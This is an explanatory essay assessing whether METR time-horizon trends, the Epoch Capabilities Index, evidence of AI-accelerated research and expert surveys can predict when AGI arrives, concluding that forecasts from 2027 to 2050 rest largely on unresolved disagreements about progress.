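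## Can trend lines and expert forecasts say when AGI will come?

Trend lines and expert forecasts can't give a reliable date for AGI. A trend line shows when some measured quantity would reach a given value if growth continued, but nobody knows which value would amount to AGI. Leading forecasts range from 2027 to 2050. Some of that range exists because forecasters define AGI differently, but much of it comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

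### Why early data cannot show where growth will stop

Growth that will soon level off can look almost the same as growth that will continue. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and keeps doubling at regular intervals. Another also starts at 1 and grows almost as fast at first, but slows as it nears a ceiling. A common formula for the slowing one is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2ⁿ)

- y is the value after n intervals.
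- K is the ceiling.

| Intervals | Steady doubling | Levelling curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

After three intervals, the curves differ by about 7%, far too little for most AI measurements to detect. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, runs from 5 to 66 hours. A levelling curve that is halfway to its ceiling is only a factor of two below steady doubling, so one measurement this uncertain couldn't distinguish them. A higher ceiling takes longer to detect. With a ceiling of 10,000, the levelling curve would be at 126 after seven intervals instead of 128.

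Time horizons have doubled about eight times since GPT-4, from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours. That rules out a ceiling of a few hours, but not one of a week or a month. The growth came first from larger networks, and later much of it came from reasoning training and better harnesses. Even if each method levels off, the trend may continue as long as researchers keep finding new ones, but the trend line doesn't show whether they will.

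### When would the trend reach a month-long task?

A working month is about 167 hours. The time needed to get there from a 16-hour horizon is:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(167 / 16)

The logarithm is 3.4, so the horizon has to double 3.4 times. METR's figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of 89 days counting from 2024, but 196 days counting from 2019. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which falls between those two figures.

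The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. Its time horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 4 hours at 80%.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 196 days | March 2028 | March 2029 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the projected date by between six months and a little over a year, and many jobs need a success rate far above 80%.

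METR's November update may support the faster rows. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would grow to 167 hours in April 2027. But this account is second-hand and the results come from a new set of tasks, so we can't simply join them to the older series.

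These dates also apply only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly well-specified software problems. OpenAI's success rates on its own two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour research tasks allow a rough comparison. If we fit METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month, we get these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 2.6 times |
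| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The calculation uses only two points, and the horizons lie outside the range of the data, but it suggests how people can disagree about the same company's progress. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. The rough fit supports his claim about the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. If that pace continued, OpenAI's agents would be able to complete half of month-long research tasks by about May 2029, roughly two years later than the date in the middle row of the table above.

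The largest omission is an agreed time horizon that would indicate AGI. The AI Futures Project has used time horizons to forecast an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would be enough even for this narrower milestone, or whether any finite one would. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he required from three years to one, at 80% success, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change of judgement alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months.

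A model with a month-long horizon could still lack abilities that many definitions of AGI require. METR's tasks don't test whether a model remembers last month's work when it starts the next job.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can follow progress after individual benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

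score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score after rescaling.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- a determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. For example, if Ann and Bob sat an easy exam, and Bob and Carla sat a hard one, Bob's two results make it possible to compare Ann with Carla.

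| Model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The top ECI score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the period since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to the estimates from METR's data. This agreement only weakly supports those estimates, because the rule of thumb comes from models in METR's sample.

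If the trend continues, the top score will be about 181 in September 2027, but nobody has established what that would mean for AGI. There is no score at which a model can do a person's job. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are level on the index. Both models failed to meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

A one-point gain on the index may not always represent the same amount of progress either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measuring the speed of AI progress requires a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. No such scale exists for AI capability, so a straight line on the ECI could be a curve on a scale that measured usefulness at work.

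### Will AI research by AI speed up the trend?

All the dates above assume a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of models could help produce the next one sooner. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this process "is starting to happen across the industry". The main outside evidence for his view is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

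The headline figure makes that evidence look more certain than it is. METR measured the change with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its competitors.

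METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but says it is "hard to say exactly how much".

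Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. But even if they are right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity needn't produce anything like a twelvefold gain in progress. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why:

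overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

- f is the share of the original work that gets faster.
- s is how many times faster that share gets.

Based on METR's report, the AI Futures Project estimates that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. That would be the result if AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast (s = 12) and left the rest unchanged. Even if AI did that 45% instantly, overall progress would be only 1.8 times as fast. Much faster progress would require AI to speed up the other 55% too, which might include waiting for experiments to run or deciding which ones are worth running. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

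Whether doubling times shrink matters much more for distant goals than for near ones. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| Change in doubling time | Next 3.4 doublings | Next 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% longer than the last | 15 months | 64 months |
| No change | 14 months | 40 months |
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 12 months | 26 months |

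The dispute hardly affects forecasts of when models will complete month-long software tasks, but it matters for forecasts of a system that needs ten more doublings.

The AI Futures Project reacted strongly to METR's report. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. Their methods give different dates:

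- Extending the recent rate of improvement in research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their detailed model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gives February 2027.

The dates are fairly close together, but they aren't independent, because several of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. One mistake there could shift several dates at once. The detailed model had also just failed a test. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November at under 4%. Selecting the runs that match the new figure corrects for the surprise, but it doesn't explain why the model was wrong. The forecasters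 tried several explanations and say they reached no strong conclusions.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts that progress is speeding up but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

Acceleration alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured a faster fall in loss, which OpenAI attributes less to research by AI than to long-term research and more computation. A burst of progress from those two sources could fade, whereas a feedback loop would tend to strengthen. In November, OpenAI still described people as a core part of its research.

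### Limits from computing power, electricity and money

Continued progress may need more computers than companies can keep adding. In an analysis on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Epoch AI found that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 380. Even if chips did 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, AI would need about 70 times as much electricity as today. If AI now uses 0.5% of the world's electricity supply, it would then need the equivalent of 35% of today's supply. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so growth in computing capacity would probably slow well before that.

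Spending has a similar limit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Three more years of 77% growth would bring that to about $4 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the current American economy. Investors might pay for that, but only if AI revenue grew almost as quickly.

Some recent gains also came from changes that companies can't repeat. For example, a developer can use 50 times as much computation for reinforcement learning by raising its share of the total from 1% to 50%, but after that the share can at most double.

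These limits would slow the trend but not necessarily stop it. Better algorithms get more from the same computers, and METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. The limits mainly weaken forecasts that extend the recent pace into the 2030s. A forecast for 2027 depends mostly on data centres that companies have already built or started building.

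### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI forecasts have been badly wrong in both directions. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965, Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but more than 60 years later they still can't.

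Recent forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. In 2026, the Institute concluded from newer benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

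People who follow AI closely have made the same mistake. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about half of the predicted 24 hours the next month, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra can complete week-long tasks, it reached the 40-hour top of her range by September. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

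*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI automating programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, using data up to July 2026. At 75%, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 44, so the scenario would finish around the end of 2028. At 65%, it would finish in mid-2029.

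In the November forecast, however, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind overall and ahead on this measure because the grade combines the scenario's predictions about many quantities, while the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up research.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median forecast for the "first general AI system" has moved later. It was 2031 in December 2024, as Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reported in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), and October 2032 in July 2026. The expected wait hardly changed, from six or seven years to a little over six, so the later date doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters found AI disappointing. Models improved greatly during those 19 months, but this hardly shortened the wait, perhaps because the question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

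Simon's overestimate and the recent underestimates don't cancel out, because Simon was wrong about whole jobs, while most of the recent underestimates concern test scores and well-specified tasks. The same person can expect too little of AI in mathematics and too much of it in office work. The recent underestimates are therefore a good reason to expect benchmark scores to rise faster than most experts predict, but a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner.

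### What current forecasts predict

Forecasts differ in what has to exist, what the forecaster assumes and how much probability the date represents.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
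| Shane Legg, September 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do typical people's cognitive tasks | 50% by 2028 | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 | None reported |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes four tests, including a school mathematics exam and a video game | Median August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotic assembly | Median October 2032 | None |
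| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | Agreement by most of an expert panel that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |

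The Institute's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Its experts gave that a median chance of 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also assumes that nobody slows development. Its forecasters want the industry to pause, so they don't treat the date as fixed. If governments or companies slowed development and the system arrived in 2031, the forecast would not have failed.

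Legg may have raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* said in September 2026 that he was still "comfortable" with 50% and thought it premature to say AGI had arrived. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that he had moved to 65% after a series of scientific results, including the Riemann proof. Its article gives no quotation or source for this, so 50% is safer to use until Legg or a major news organisation confirms the change. A rise to 65% would mean he thought the new evidence was nearly twice as likely if AGI was coming by 2028 as if it wasn't.

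It might also take a while to know whether Legg was right. In his proposed test, according to The Decoder, a system must first succeed at every typical human cognitive task. Teams of people with full access to the system's workings then search for weaknesses for months and must find none.

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast faster than Legg has. In December 2025, he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The same article reports that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. That is a reason to give his public dates less weight than a forecast that someone will score for accuracy.

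The most alarming forecasts come from a small community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of a government, within six months. It adds that Christiano and Cotra are married and that most people in the community still expect such risks to be a few years away. Members of a small group read the same reports and discuss them with each other, so their similar forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

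### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

We can estimate how much the definition of AGI changes the forecast date by comparing forecasts for different milestones from the same source. Legg expects "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. On Metaculus, the median dates for the weaker and stronger systems are four years apart. These differences in definition therefore move the date by roughly three to six years, while the forecasts in the table span more than 20.

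Wording can have a much larger effect even if the meaning barely changes. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked some of them when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and the median was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the answers should have been close together, but they were 69 years apart. At least some respondents can't have had a settled view of the date. The survey's medians also move a great deal over time. In 2022, the median for every task was 2060, 13 years later than the 2023 median.

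Definitions can't explain the largest disagreement. The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier date even though its systems must beat top experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute asks only about beating the 90th percentile. The Institute also has requirements for cost and commercial availability, and most of its panel must agree that AGI exists. These conditions might delay the date by a few years, but hardly by 20.

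Some of the difference may come from timing, since the Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra, METR's report and the Riemann proof. The rest is disagreement about whether success at checkable tasks will soon extend to whole jobs. The AI Futures Project forecasts that agents will be taking over research at the leading companies by late 2027. If agents still fail most of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks by then, as they did in October 2026, that forecast will have been much too early.
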